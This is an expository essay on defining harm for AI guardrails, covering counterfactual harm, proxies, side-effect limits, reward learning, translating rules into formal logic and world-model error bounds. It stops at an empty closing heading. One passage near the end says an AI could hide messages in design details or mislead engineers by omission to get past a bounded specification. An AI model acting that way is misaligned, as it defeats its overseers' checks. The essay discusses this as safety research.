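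Beckers and colleagues take survival as the default, and their figures for the mild and harsh drugs are quite different from those of Richens's team. The harsh drug harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, including the deaths of people whom the disease would otherwise have killed. The mild drug harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after taking it and four in five of those would have survived on the harsh drug. On the same assumptions, leaving everybody untreated would harm 46% of patients, because 50% would die and only 4% of all patients would have died whichever drug they took.

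These numbers depend on which drugs exist. If the harsh drug had never been invented, the mild drug would harm nobody, because the patients it fails to cure would have had no better alternative. If a drug that cures everyone came out, the mild drug would start to harm 20% of its users, even though its effects on them hadn't changed. Richens and colleagues object that this isn't how medicine usually counts harm. Doctors would normally call the mild drug less effective for some patients, and call it harmful only if it did worse than no treatment.

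Simply adding up expected harm can also conflict with people's preferences. Beckers and colleagues suppose that driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and that driving 20% slower halves it. Minimising expected harm favours the slower car, but most people want the faster one. They therefore allow a weighting function that replaces each probability with the importance people attach to it, and show that giving the extra risk zero weight favours the faster car. This may describe buyers' preferences well, but zero weight would be a strange choice for a guardrail, which would then ignore one avoidable fatal accident in every two million trips.

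### Preemption, omission and the choice of baseline

Preemption is the standard objection to but-for accounts of harm. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so a but-for account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him.

Beckers and colleagues use separate variables for "killed by the heart attack" and "killed by the cannonball". The cannonball didn't kill Batman, so they hold that variable at "no" and remove the heart attack. Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by counting only effects along chosen causal paths. When Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have robbed him, they ignore the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's, and find that Alice harmed him.

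Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose paths can tailor the result. The reply is that people do ask different questions in different cases, and Richens and colleagues support this with two stories. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, she shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that the theft harmed him, and the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that the shooting didn't. Yet the two stories have the same causal model apart from the labels, and their outcomes rank in the same order. No calculation that uses only the model and this ranking can give both verdicts, so someone also has to judge which effects count.

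The contrastive definition has its own awkward cases. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer can try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer doesn't try, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues point out that if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. The strict version doesn't help, because the alternative was no worse than what happened.

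Omissions raise the question of when failing to help someone counts as harming them. If Batman considers giving Robin his golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him. Both teams avoid this conclusion by making "no clubs" the baseline, though they accept that the baseline can change. Beckers and colleagues say that Robin might have a complaint if he were a caddy who had received new clubs every season, and Richens and colleagues say the same of a customer who has paid for clubs that a shop clerk withholds.

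A default action can be more flexible than a default utility. Suppose Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club, and Alice, who doesn't know this, keeps her clubs instead of giving him one. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice's choice also counts as harm, since Bob would have been safe with a club. Richens and colleagues avoid this by giving Alice her own default action, which is to keep her clubs. Beckers and colleagues let the default utility vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context, so the same default utility applies to both.

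Measuring harm against a default action has a different weakness. Beckers and colleagues think a doctor who follows the guidelines clearly harms a patient who has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the treatment. But if the guideline treatment is the default, the harm is zero, because the doctor did what the default prescribes. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that choosing an action as the default doesn't imply it is morally right or harmless. Somebody who wants to know what the drug did would compare it with no treatment.

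That answer is fair, but it is less useful to the designer of a guardrail, who has to fix the baseline in advance. The action chosen as the baseline will pass every check, since it can't do worse than itself. If the baseline is no treatment and the limit on harm is 5%, the guardrail blocks the harsh drug even when no other drug exists, and 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20. Beckers and colleagues consider this a serious fault in the choice of default. It affects the utility-based rule of Richens's team less, because that rule also counts the benefit. With no other drug available, their agent gives the harsh drug for any λ below 3, because 0.8 − 0.1λ is then more than 0.5.

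Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls Betty from a river and breaks Betty's arm. Shiffrin holds that Veronica harmed Betty, because Veronica could have rescued her without breaking it. Under the contrastive definition, the answer depends on whether the model includes such a rescue and whether the default is an unbroken arm or merely survival. Beckers and colleagues treat a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence the same way. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or crashing more severely into a stationary car, and under that model the car harmed the driver but didn't strictly harm him. The driver adds a third option, an alert that would have let him steer clear, and concludes that the car did strictly harm him.

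Bradley concluded from such problems that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues reply that causal models can handle the examples, and that when people still disagree, the model shows which assumption they disagree about. That would be valuable in court, where people can argue over each assumption after an accident. But an AI that checks each action needs the baseline, the alternatives and the relevant paths settled before it acts, so a verifier can't yet use a definition of harm that leaves them open.

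### How hard it is to compute

With a complete causal model, checking for but-for harm takes little extra computation. In a simulation, the checker has access to the random numbers that stand for the background factors. It can use the same numbers to run the model with the proposed action and with the default, then compare the results, which takes roughly twice the computation of a single run.

The contrastive definition can require far more work, because the checker also has to search for variables to hold at their actual values. With 30 variables, there are about a billion sets to try. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, as Halpern had already shown for actual causation. Problems in DP combine showing that one thing exists with showing that another does not. Here the checker has to find an alternative action and a set of held variables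 that give a better outcome, and also show that no smaller part of the action would have been enough. Computing the amount of harm is complete for a related class, and the checker can do it by repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts. The known methods for either problem take exponential time in the worst case.

These results assume that the checker knows every background factor. A guardrail that acts under uncertainty about these factors must also average over their possible values, which leads to the counting problems described in the previous section.

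Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to be a major obstacle, because many practical cases involve few variables, and larger ones often have symmetries that simplify the search. They also say that but-for causation is often good enough and makes the problem feasible, although it doesn't handle the cases of preemption that motivated their definition. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple dose model has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, so nobody can list the possibilities. Beckers and colleagues' optimism seems reasonable for an inquiry into one accident, where a few variables may be enough, but it is less convincing for an AI that checks actions in a large and detailed world model.

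### What perfect predictions leave open

Suppose a world model correctly predicts the result of every possible trial. For a disease with one drug, it predicts that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with the drug. Even with unlimited computing power, these predictions aren't enough to determine how many people the drug harms.

In the comparison with no treatment, let h be the share of patients who would live only without the drug. Since 50% live without it, the share who live either way is 0.5 − h. Since 20% die with it, the share who die either way is 0.2 − h. The remaining 0.3 + h live only with the drug. None of these shares can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

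| What happens to the patient | Mild drug | Harsh drug | Most harmful possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Lives only with the drug | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Lives only without the drug | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

In every column, 80% survive with the drug and 50% without it, so a trial of any size would give the same survival rates. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data limit a quantity to a range but don't fix its value. In general, the harmed share is at most the survival rate without the drug or the death rate with it, whichever is smaller. Richens and colleagues give this upper bound and credit it to Tian and Pearl (2000). The share is at least the amount by which the drug lowers survival, or zero if survival doesn't fall.

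Switching to the contrastive definition doesn't remove the problem. The figure of 16% for the mild drug assumes that the patients it fails respond to the harsh drug as other patients do. If they were exactly the allergic patients, the harsh drug would kill them all, so the mild drug would harm nobody. If none of them were allergic, the mild drug would harm 20%.

A programmer could build any column of the table into a simulator without noticing. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each patient, who survives untreated if it is below 0.5 and survives with the drug if it is below 0.8. The drug harms nobody, since everyone who would survive untreated also survives with it. If the program instead lets treated patients survive when the number is above 0.2, the drug kills the 20% with the lowest numbers, all of whom would have lived without it. If it draws separate numbers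 for the treated and untreated cases, the harmed share is 10%. The three programs predict every trial equally well, but a guardrail with a 5% limit on the harmed share would approve the drug under the first program and block it under the other two.

The dose experiment depended on a choice of this kind. Richens and colleagues assumed that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would be the same at any dose, so it cancelled out of the comparison. If they had drawn it independently for each dose, the model would have predicted the same trial results but a larger expected harm.

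This qualifies Skalse's claim that detecting harm may not be very hard once the world model and the definition exist. A world model that gives the probability of each next state is enough for a definition based on states. Under a counterfactual definition, the same model may not determine whether an action is harmful, however well it predicts the results of trials. Such a definition therefore requires more work at the modelling stage, where somebody must justify assumptions about background factors that may never be observed.

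Richens and colleagues use the same gap to prove a more general result. They call an objective factual if it can be calculated from actions, contexts and outcomes alone. Expected utility and the rewards in standard machine learning are both factual. Under mild conditions, every factual objective will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. The proof constructs two environments that have identical outcome statistics but differ in which action is more harmful. A factual objective scores the actions the same way in both, so it must favour a needlessly harmful action in at least one.

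They conclude that safe agents need counterfactual reasoning. But even an agent that reasons counterfactually can't tell the two environments apart if it has only the outcome statistics. Their theorem that a harm-averse objective never has this fault assumes that the agent knows the true causal model.

When the model is uncertain, they suggest using the upper bound on harm. This is safe, but it assigns a harm of 20% to both drugs, so a guardrail with a limit of 15% would block the mild drug, which never kills anyone. Better data can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. Without the drug, 10% survive in one group and 90% in the other, and with the drug 80% survive in both. In the frailer group, the drug harms between 0% and 10% of patients. In the healthier group, it lowers survival by ten points, so it harms between 10% and 20%. Overall, it harms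 between 5% and 15% of patients, and a doctor can avoid some of that harm by not giving the drug to the healthier group.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer also can't, in general, infer from a well-trained AI's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be. This holds even when they assume that the AI acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. For example, an AI that maximises survival would give the drug whether it believed that the drug harms nobody or one patient in five. The observer can infer bounds on such beliefs. Bellot and colleagues trace the tradition of work on causal bounds to Robins, Manski and Pearl.

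Bellot and colleagues also show that an AI's correct predictions in training may not determine what it will do in a new situation. Suppose a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, and is then deployed to patients whose blood pressure another medicine keeps at a fixed value. In one causal model that fits everything the AI saw in training, the treatments now succeed in 20% and 80% of cases. In another that fits equally well, they succeed in 80% and 40%, so the AI would choose the first treatment instead of the second. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out one of the AI's options, and it is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in training. They take such results to support the case for designing world models deliberately. A deliberate design can make the causal assumptions explicit, though somebody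 still has to find evidence for them.

We can sometimes decide whether to approve a drug without knowing what share of patients it harms. Beckers and colleagues describe a recent debate in medicine in which Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of giving a treatment if it improves survival on average. Mueller and Pearl would give more weight to the people it harms than to the people it saves. Under the usual rule, the harmed share doesn't matter, and an increase in survival from 50% to 80% is enough to approve the drug. If each patient harmed counts as much as w patients saved, the drug passes when the saved share, 0.3 + h, is greater than w × h, where h is the harmed share. For any w below 2.5, this holds even at the highest possible harmed share of 20%, so the survival rates are still enough to approve the drug. If w is 10, the drug passes only when it harms fewer than about 3.3% of patients,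 and we can't tell from the survival rates whether it does.

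## What can stand in for a full definition of harm?

Anyone who wants to use a causal definition of harm has to choose a baseline, list the alternatives and justify assumptions about what would have happened to each person. Many designers would rather write down something simpler that rules out most harm, or enough of it for the job at hand. Dalrymple and colleagues place the options on a scale from 0 to 7:

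| Level | What the designer provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No specification |
| 1 | A group of people who judge the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks decide what some of the terms refer to |
| 5 | Formal rules that an AI puts together from parts that people have audited |
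| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad safety properties |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want in any situation |

The scale ranks specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked, so a correct rule at level 3 may protect people better than a level 6 rule that contains a mistake. A finished causal definition of harm would probably belong at level 6, and the substitutes described below mostly rank lower.

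### Narrow rules

A narrow rule forbids one kind of event without mentioning harm. It might forbid an AI from copying itself to another computer, or a robot arm from entering a marked area. These rules belong at level 3. Engineers routinely write them for robots that must avoid collisions and drones that must stay within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues list other systems that they think need no complex specification, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time.

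To check the rule against copying, the verifier needs a model of the computers and the connections between them, but not of people. The designer still has to define what counts as a copy. An exact duplicate of the AI's files is easy to define, but the AI might instead train a smaller model to imitate itself, or send somebody instructions for rebuilding it. Each extra case the definition covers adds something the verifier's model has to predict.

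Narrow rules fail when harm happens in a way they don't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a sensor that detects tampering and erases its private keys, the secret numbers it uses to sign its readings. An AI that opened the sensor couldn't then use those keys to sign false readings. But it could put a photograph in front of an untouched camera, which would then sign an accurate picture of the photograph. A rule about software can also fail because of the hardware's physical properties, which attackers have exploited to break into some formally verified systems.

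In the DNA synthesiser example, broadening the rule makes the checker harder to build. A checker can compare a requested sequence with a list of known pathogens without any knowledge of biology, but it would miss a new and equally dangerous sequence. A rule against every sequence that could help to make a pathogen or a toxin would cover the new one, but the checker would then need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which is far harder to produce than a list.

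### Proxies

A proxy is something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm. For example, a hospital might count deaths within 30 days of surgery. The check then needs a model that predicts this count, but the designer doesn't have to define harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can reliably match our judgements of harm in normal situations but diverge from them once somebody optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The hospital could improve its figure by turning away the sickest patients, or by keeping dying patients on life support until day 31.

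A guardrail uses the proxy as a limit rather than a goal, so an AI gains nothing by pushing the count far below the limit. This removes only part of the pressure on the proxy, because the AI still looks for the best way to do its task among the plans that pass. Suppose it can choose from a million plans, of which 10,000 would harm somebody, and the proxy catches 99.9% of the harmful ones, so ten get through. If the AI picked at random from the plans that pass, it would pick one of those ten about once in 100,000 tries.

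But plans that ignore people's safety are often faster or cheaper. If the ten harmful plans are also the ten best ways to do the task, an AI that searches thoroughly will pick one of them every time, even if it has no goal of causing harm and no information about the proxy. The proxy's error rate on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to how well it will restrain a capable planner, and Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that specifications for such systems may have to be highly accurate.

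### Limits on side effects

Another option is a condition that is stricter than necessary, which rules out every unsafe action but also many safe ones. For example, one could require that an AI have no incentive to influence or learn about the outside world. That would rule out most of what people want from a household robot.

A milder condition limits how much the AI may change. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability, which counts the future states that an action puts out of reach. In its simplest form it is:

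d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max{0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)}, summed over all N possible states x

Here s is the state after the action, and b is the baseline, the state that would exist if the AI had done nothing. R(s, x) is 1 if the AI could still get from s to x, and 0 if it couldn't. The result, d, is the share of all states that the AI could have reached from b but can't reach from s. A guardrail could block any action for which d is above some limit.

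The verifier doesn't need a definition of harm for this check, but it does need a model of which states remain reachable from which others. For the plant with forty parts, it must consider a trillion states unless it can exploit the plant's structure.

This measure can rate breaking a cup as equal to or worse than burning a child. Suppose a robot's model of a kitchen contains only a cup, which is whole or broken, and a child's arm, which is unhurt or burnt. There are four states, and at the start the robot could reach all of them. If it breaks the cup, only the two states with a broken cup remain, so d is 0.5. If it burns the child and the burn never heals, d is also 0.5. If the burn is very painful but heals completely after two weeks, all four states are reachable again and d is 0. A limit of 0.4 would therefore stop the robot from breaking the cup but allow the burn that heals.

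Weighting each state by how much people care about it could fix this, but choosing the weights would be much the same job as defining harm.

Like the causal definitions, the measure depends on the baseline. Suppose a medical robot cures a patient who would otherwise have died. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, she is dead in that world, so killing her afterwards makes nothing unreachable that was reachable in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by using a baseline in which the AI does nothing from the present moment on. The patient is alive in that baseline, so the measure counts killing her as an impact.

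### Learning the specification from people

A designer can try to infer rules from what people do instead of writing them. In reward learning, the designer assumes that a reward function captures a person's preferences, and estimates that function from data such as that person's choices. The function assigns a number to each situation or action. A check could then reject actions whose predicted reward is too low. The designer doesn't have to define harm, but does have to specify how people's choices reflect their preferences.

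Even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the reward function. In the kettle example, the longer route lowered the risk to the child from 0.0062 to 0.0005. Suppose this route takes ten seconds longer, and a parent who carries the kettle every morning always chooses it. If a burn is as bad for her as c seconds of delay, her choice shows that 0.0057 × c is greater than 10, so c is more than about 1,750, or half an hour. Watching her for another thousand mornings would not narrow the range further, because a parent who would accept a day's delay to prevent a burn and a parent who would accept a year's delay would both choose the longer route every time.

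The difference matters as soon as the robot faces a new choice. Suppose it could remove the remaining risk of 0.0005 by waiting an hour for the child to leave the kitchen. Waiting is worthwhile only if c is more than 7.2 million seconds, or about 83 days, and the parent's mornings give no information about whether c is that large. Observing more varied choices would narrow the range, but nobody can observe choices in situations that have never come up.

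Dalrymple and colleagues say that most sources of data leave the reward function undetermined in this way even in the limit of infinite data, citing work going back to Ng and Russell (2000). In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good.

Many methods are also very sensitive to their assumptions about the data. Suppose the parent takes the short route half the time because she is still sleepy. An algorithm that assumes she always acts on her preferences would conclude that she is indifferent between the routes, and that a burn is no worse than half an hour's delay. People might not notice the mistake, because a learned reward function is usually a neural network that nobody can read.

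A specification at level 4 keeps more of the content readable. A person writes the rule, such as "hot liquid must never touch a person", and neural networks learn only to recognise hot liquids, people and touching. Anyone can check that the rule is right. But a network that has never seen a child hiding under a blanket might not recognise her as a person, and then even a perfect proof about the rule wouldn't protect her.

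Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the situation as a game between a person and an AI. Both have the same reward function, but only the person knows it, so the AI does best by asking questions and listening to corrections. One could then try to prove that the AI benefits the person in this game. The proof would still need a model of how the person's behaviour relates to her preferences, so the sleepy parent would raise the same problem.

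### Rules in ordinary language

At level 2, a language model judges each proposed action against a plain-language rule such as "never give harmful advice", which takes a few seconds to write. The check needs no formal definition of harm, but the rule's meaning then depends on how one black-box model interprets it, so a proof or a bound has nothing precise to refer to.

Bengio would have people describe the kind of harm they care about in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or by using a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would then consider every plausible interpretation of those words, given everything it knows about human culture, rather than rely on a single reading. He advises against asking people to label examples of harm because an AI could too easily overfit them, learning their peculiarities instead of the concept.

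Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes how this might work mathematically. An AI would learn to treat each sentence as a random variable, a quantity whose value is uncertain, and would represent the sentence's ambiguity as a probability distribution over formal meanings. The probability that an action breaks a rule is then:

P(broken | a) = Σ P(m) × P(broken | m, a), summed over all possible meanings m

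Take the rule "never leave a hot drink near the child", and a robot that wants to put a mug on the counter for ten minutes. With invented numbers:

| Meaning of "near" | Probability of this meaning | Probability that the action breaks the rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the child's reach | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Within one metre | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| In the same room | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

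The total is 0.195, and about half of it comes from the least likely meaning. Averaging already makes the guardrail fairly cautious, and requiring it to satisfy every plausible meaning at once would make it much more cautious. Either way, somebody has to make sure the meaning people intended is on the list and has a reasonable probability.

In a later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give each valid statement a variable that is either true or false. "Red is the best color" isn't valid because it doesn't describe a definite fact about the world. Adding context can make it valid, such as by naming a person who prefers red to other colours.

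It isn't obvious whether the claim "this advice is harmful" is definitely true or false. One could replace it with the claim that most doctors would call the advice harmful, which is definitely true or false. But the doctors' opinion would then be a proxy for harm, and an AI could find advice whose harm doctors tend to overlook.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that a predictor has semantic coverage if it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically justify doing so. They assume without proof that enough data and computation will produce this. They argue informally that a wrong reading would fit badly with all the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions in which the same idea turns up. They recommend testing the assumption in any real system, for instance by checking whether answers change when somebody rephrases the question.

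The argument is more convincing for "boiling", which people can measure with a thermometer, than for "harm". People disagree about what counts as harm in difficult cases, so several interpretations of the word might fit the data almost equally well. A predictor with semantic coverage would remain uncertain between them, and people would still have to decide which one the guardrail should enforce.

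### Translating sentences into formal rules

An AI can also translate a sentence into a formal rule once, before the rule is used, and people can then inspect the result. If they audit every part, the specification reaches level 5. Recent measurements of how often such translations are correct vary widely.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Translations often have correct syntax but the wrong meaning, so a verifier will accept them and may then prove that a plan obeys a rule nobody intended. The reviewers give most of their main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies.

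In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into the programming language Prolog. The model got 12 right when translating directly, and 15 when the prompt made it identify who may do what and then describe the traffic scene before writing the logic. With only twenty rules, this difference could be partly chance, and newer models would probably do better.

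The experiment also shows why these translations are difficult. One rule forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line from overtaking by using the oncoming lane. To formalise it, the model had to add that the road has at least two lanes, that the line separates traffic going in opposite directions, and that using the oncoming lane means entering it. Drivers know all this, so the courts had no reason to write it down.

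Scores can be much higher when the sentences are clear. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that generates several candidate formulas in temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, and uses the differences in their meaning to improve the result. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets, but the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, which real rules also contain. For driving law, the main limitation they found was that the formal language lacked basic terms the rules needed.

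Translations into formal language are hard to check. In one popular method, an AI translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a language model judges whether the result means the same as the original. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that this method put the accuracy of a set of translated mathematical statements at 97%, whereas a manual check put it at 67%. Logical tools can find contradictions and redundant rules, but a consistent set of rules can still have the wrong meaning. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a translator may leave out a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition, and that nothing in the translation step rules out these errors.

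Human auditing is less reliable than level 5 might suggest. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to the rules that decide who may use which parts of a computer system. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time, rising to 93% with a tool that works out which requests the rules allow and describes them in readable form. This suggests people audit a rule much better when they can see its consequences than when they see only its text.

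The largest recent attempt with a realistic policy comes from the company Sondera. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate into code an 88-rule policy for AI agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written the policy with an AI's help and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of the agents against their translated rules and some extra rules from the earlier researchers' software.

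On ordinary tasks, the formal rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write data. They blocked 85 of 86 runs in which the hand-coded rules had already prevented every violation those rules covered. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to the formal rules' broader coverage of the policy. Two of the formal rules that were triggered most often required the agent to restate who the patient was, and to get confirmation, before writing anything. An agent that never does either would break both rules every time it tried to write, even if the data were correct.

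The results don't include a measure of whether an agent could still do useful work under these rules, so they can't show whether the translation faithfully captured a strict policy or made it stricter than intended. A policy of this size also needs each rule to be translated very accurately. Even if each rule independently had a 96.4% chance of being right, the chance that all 88 were right would be only about 4%.

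### Where the definition ends and the world model begins

Formalising the traffic rules required facts about roads, and formalising the rule that the chatbot must never give harmful advice requires many more facts. "Take ibuprofen for your headache" is good advice for most people, but it can seriously harm somebody with kidney disease. A designer can put this fact into the specification as a rule against recommending ibuprofen to people with kidney disease, and the world model then needs to represent only the user's medical condition. Or the designer can write a short rule against making the user ill, and the world model then has to predict what ibuprofen does to kidneys.

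Somebody has to supply the medical knowledge in both cases, and whether we call it part of the definition or part of the model is mostly a matter of labelling. A chatbot that talks about everything would need an endless list of rules under the first approach and a model of nearly everything under the second. Medical facts also don't settle every case. Advice to leave a secure job might make someone poorer and happier, and people could agree on all its effects but disagree about whether it harmed them.

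Designers can sometimes make the specification easier by applying it to a larger system. For example, nobody knows how to formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but designers can instead require that the whole car never hit anybody. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach. The rule no longer has to define recognition, but the world model now has to predict how often the camera will miss a pedestrian and what the car will do then.

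### Is an adequate specification as hard as human values?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that these substitutes only postpone the problem. Any specification short of level 7 leaves out something people care about, so a very capable AI may find plans that satisfy the specification but that people would hate. A safe specification would therefore have to cover nearly everything that matters to people, and writing it would be about as hard as specifying human values in general.

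Influence on people's minds may be the most difficult case. A good teacher can change what a student believes about almost everything, and so can a skilled manipulator. A rule that permits the teacher and forbids the manipulator has to distinguish changes the student would welcome on reflection from changes she wouldn't. Nobody has a formal account of that distinction. A very conservative rule would avoid the issue by forbidding both, but an AI under enough rules of this kind might do nothing, or might keep the world on whatever path is least harmful according to its specification.

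Supporters reply that a system with a limited task needs only a limited specification of harm. Robots that install solar panels, for example, could have rules against injuring animals and against irreversibly changing existing buildings, and could be limited to a fixed script when they talk to people. Nobody would then have to define manipulation, because a person could read every sentence the robots will ever say. Supporters think such systems could do a lot of valuable work. Some accept that this approach doesn't make a highly capable general-purpose chatbot safe, and that doing so would first require solving the larger problem of values.

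The reply works only if the boundary holds. An AI that designs the solar panels never talks to their users, but it could hide a message in irrelevant details of the design, or mislead the engineers by leaving something out. Supporters hope to make this unlikely by training the AI to prefer simple designs, which leave less room for hidden messages. Critics answer that a strategic omission needn't make the design more complex. The disagreement is partly about how capable the AI is, because a fixed script and a simple design protect much better against a mediocre planner than against a brilliant one.

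Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't special to their design. They expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For the rule about hot drinks, an AI could point out that the mug on the counter is allowed under one meaning of "near" and forbidden under another, and the parent could say which she meant. This uses people's judgement well, but only in cases they understand well enough to judge.

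Even a bounded specification takes some care. A rule against irreversible changes to buildings would stop the robots from drilling into the roof, which they have to do to attach the panels. Somebody would have to list the holes, brackets and cables the job requires as exceptions. For solar panels this is manageable, because roofers already know what a normal installation does to a roof.

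## How accurate must the world model be, and how can one be built?

The rule that lets the robots drill only the listed holes cannot protect a roof unless somebody can predict what the drill will do to it. If the world model leaves out a water pipe under the tiles, the verifier will approve a hole through the pipe.

### How errors in the model reach the check

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon), whatever has happened before. Suppose also that somebody has proved that the AI obeys the specification for n steps in the model. Then the AI will obey it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the probability that the model makes no mistake in n steps. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee weakens like this:

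| Steps | Guaranteed probability of obeying the specification |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 |

To guarantee a 99% chance of no violations over 5,000 steps, the model could be wrong only about twice in a million steps. This bound is pessimistic because it counts every mistake as a violation. Mispredicting a chair's position, for example, will usually cause no harm, but the proof can't assume this.

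Often a model is never completely wrong, but its probabilities are all slightly off. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, covers this case. It limits how far the value of a policy in the model can be from its value in the real world:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's expected total reward in the real world, and V̂ ("V hat") is its expected total reward in the model. For a safety check, the reward could be 1 for each step on which nobody gets hurt and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, it is as if the process had a 1% chance of ending after each step, so the highest possible value is 100 safe steps.

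The term ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any state, which here means an error in the definition of harm. The term ε_T is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. If a model of the strained chemical plant puts the probability of failure within the hour at 0.01 instead of 0.02, and the probability of staying strained at 0.49 instead of 0.48, then ε_T is 0.02.

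With these figures and a perfect definition of harm, the lemma allows an error of 99 safe steps out of 100, so it is almost useless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof overstates the possible error. It counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. They instead track the overlap, which is the share of the probability that the model and the real world assign to the same states. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which reduces the possible error from 99 steps to about 50. They also construct an example that reaches this bound exactly, so improving it would require further assumptions.

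The overlap also limits the error in action checks. If the system never leaves a harmful state once it enters one, the model's probability of harm within t steps is off by at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. This matches the bound of Dalrymple's team, with ε_T/2 in place of ε.

For the strained plant, the limit over three hours is 0.030. The model's actual error is 0.017, since it predicts a risk of 0.017 and the true risk is 0.034. Over an infinite horizon, the limit rises to 1, but the actual error is only 0.019, because a strained plant usually recovers within a few hours. Long horizons are much less of a problem for systems that recover by themselves.

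Even so, the model has underestimated the risk by half, and a guardrail with a limit of 2% would wrongly let the AI strain the plant. When the tolerable risk is tiny, the model has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a model predicts zero risk of harm over 100 steps, and we want to use the overlap bound to show that the true risk is below one in a million. The model may then misplace only about one part in a hundred million of the probability at each step.

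Over long horizons, small errors in the model matter more than small errors in the definition. Over 100 steps without discounting, an error of 0.01 per step in the definition's score changes the expected number of safe steps by at most 1. If the next-state probabilities are off by 0.01, Lobel and Parr's bound allows a change of about 21, because an early mistake can put the model in the wrong state for all the later steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast from the original lemma, where the effect of model error grows with the square of the horizon. The definition still needs care, because one that leaves out burns altogether has an error of 1 wherever somebody gets burned.

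### When the AI searches for the model's mistakes

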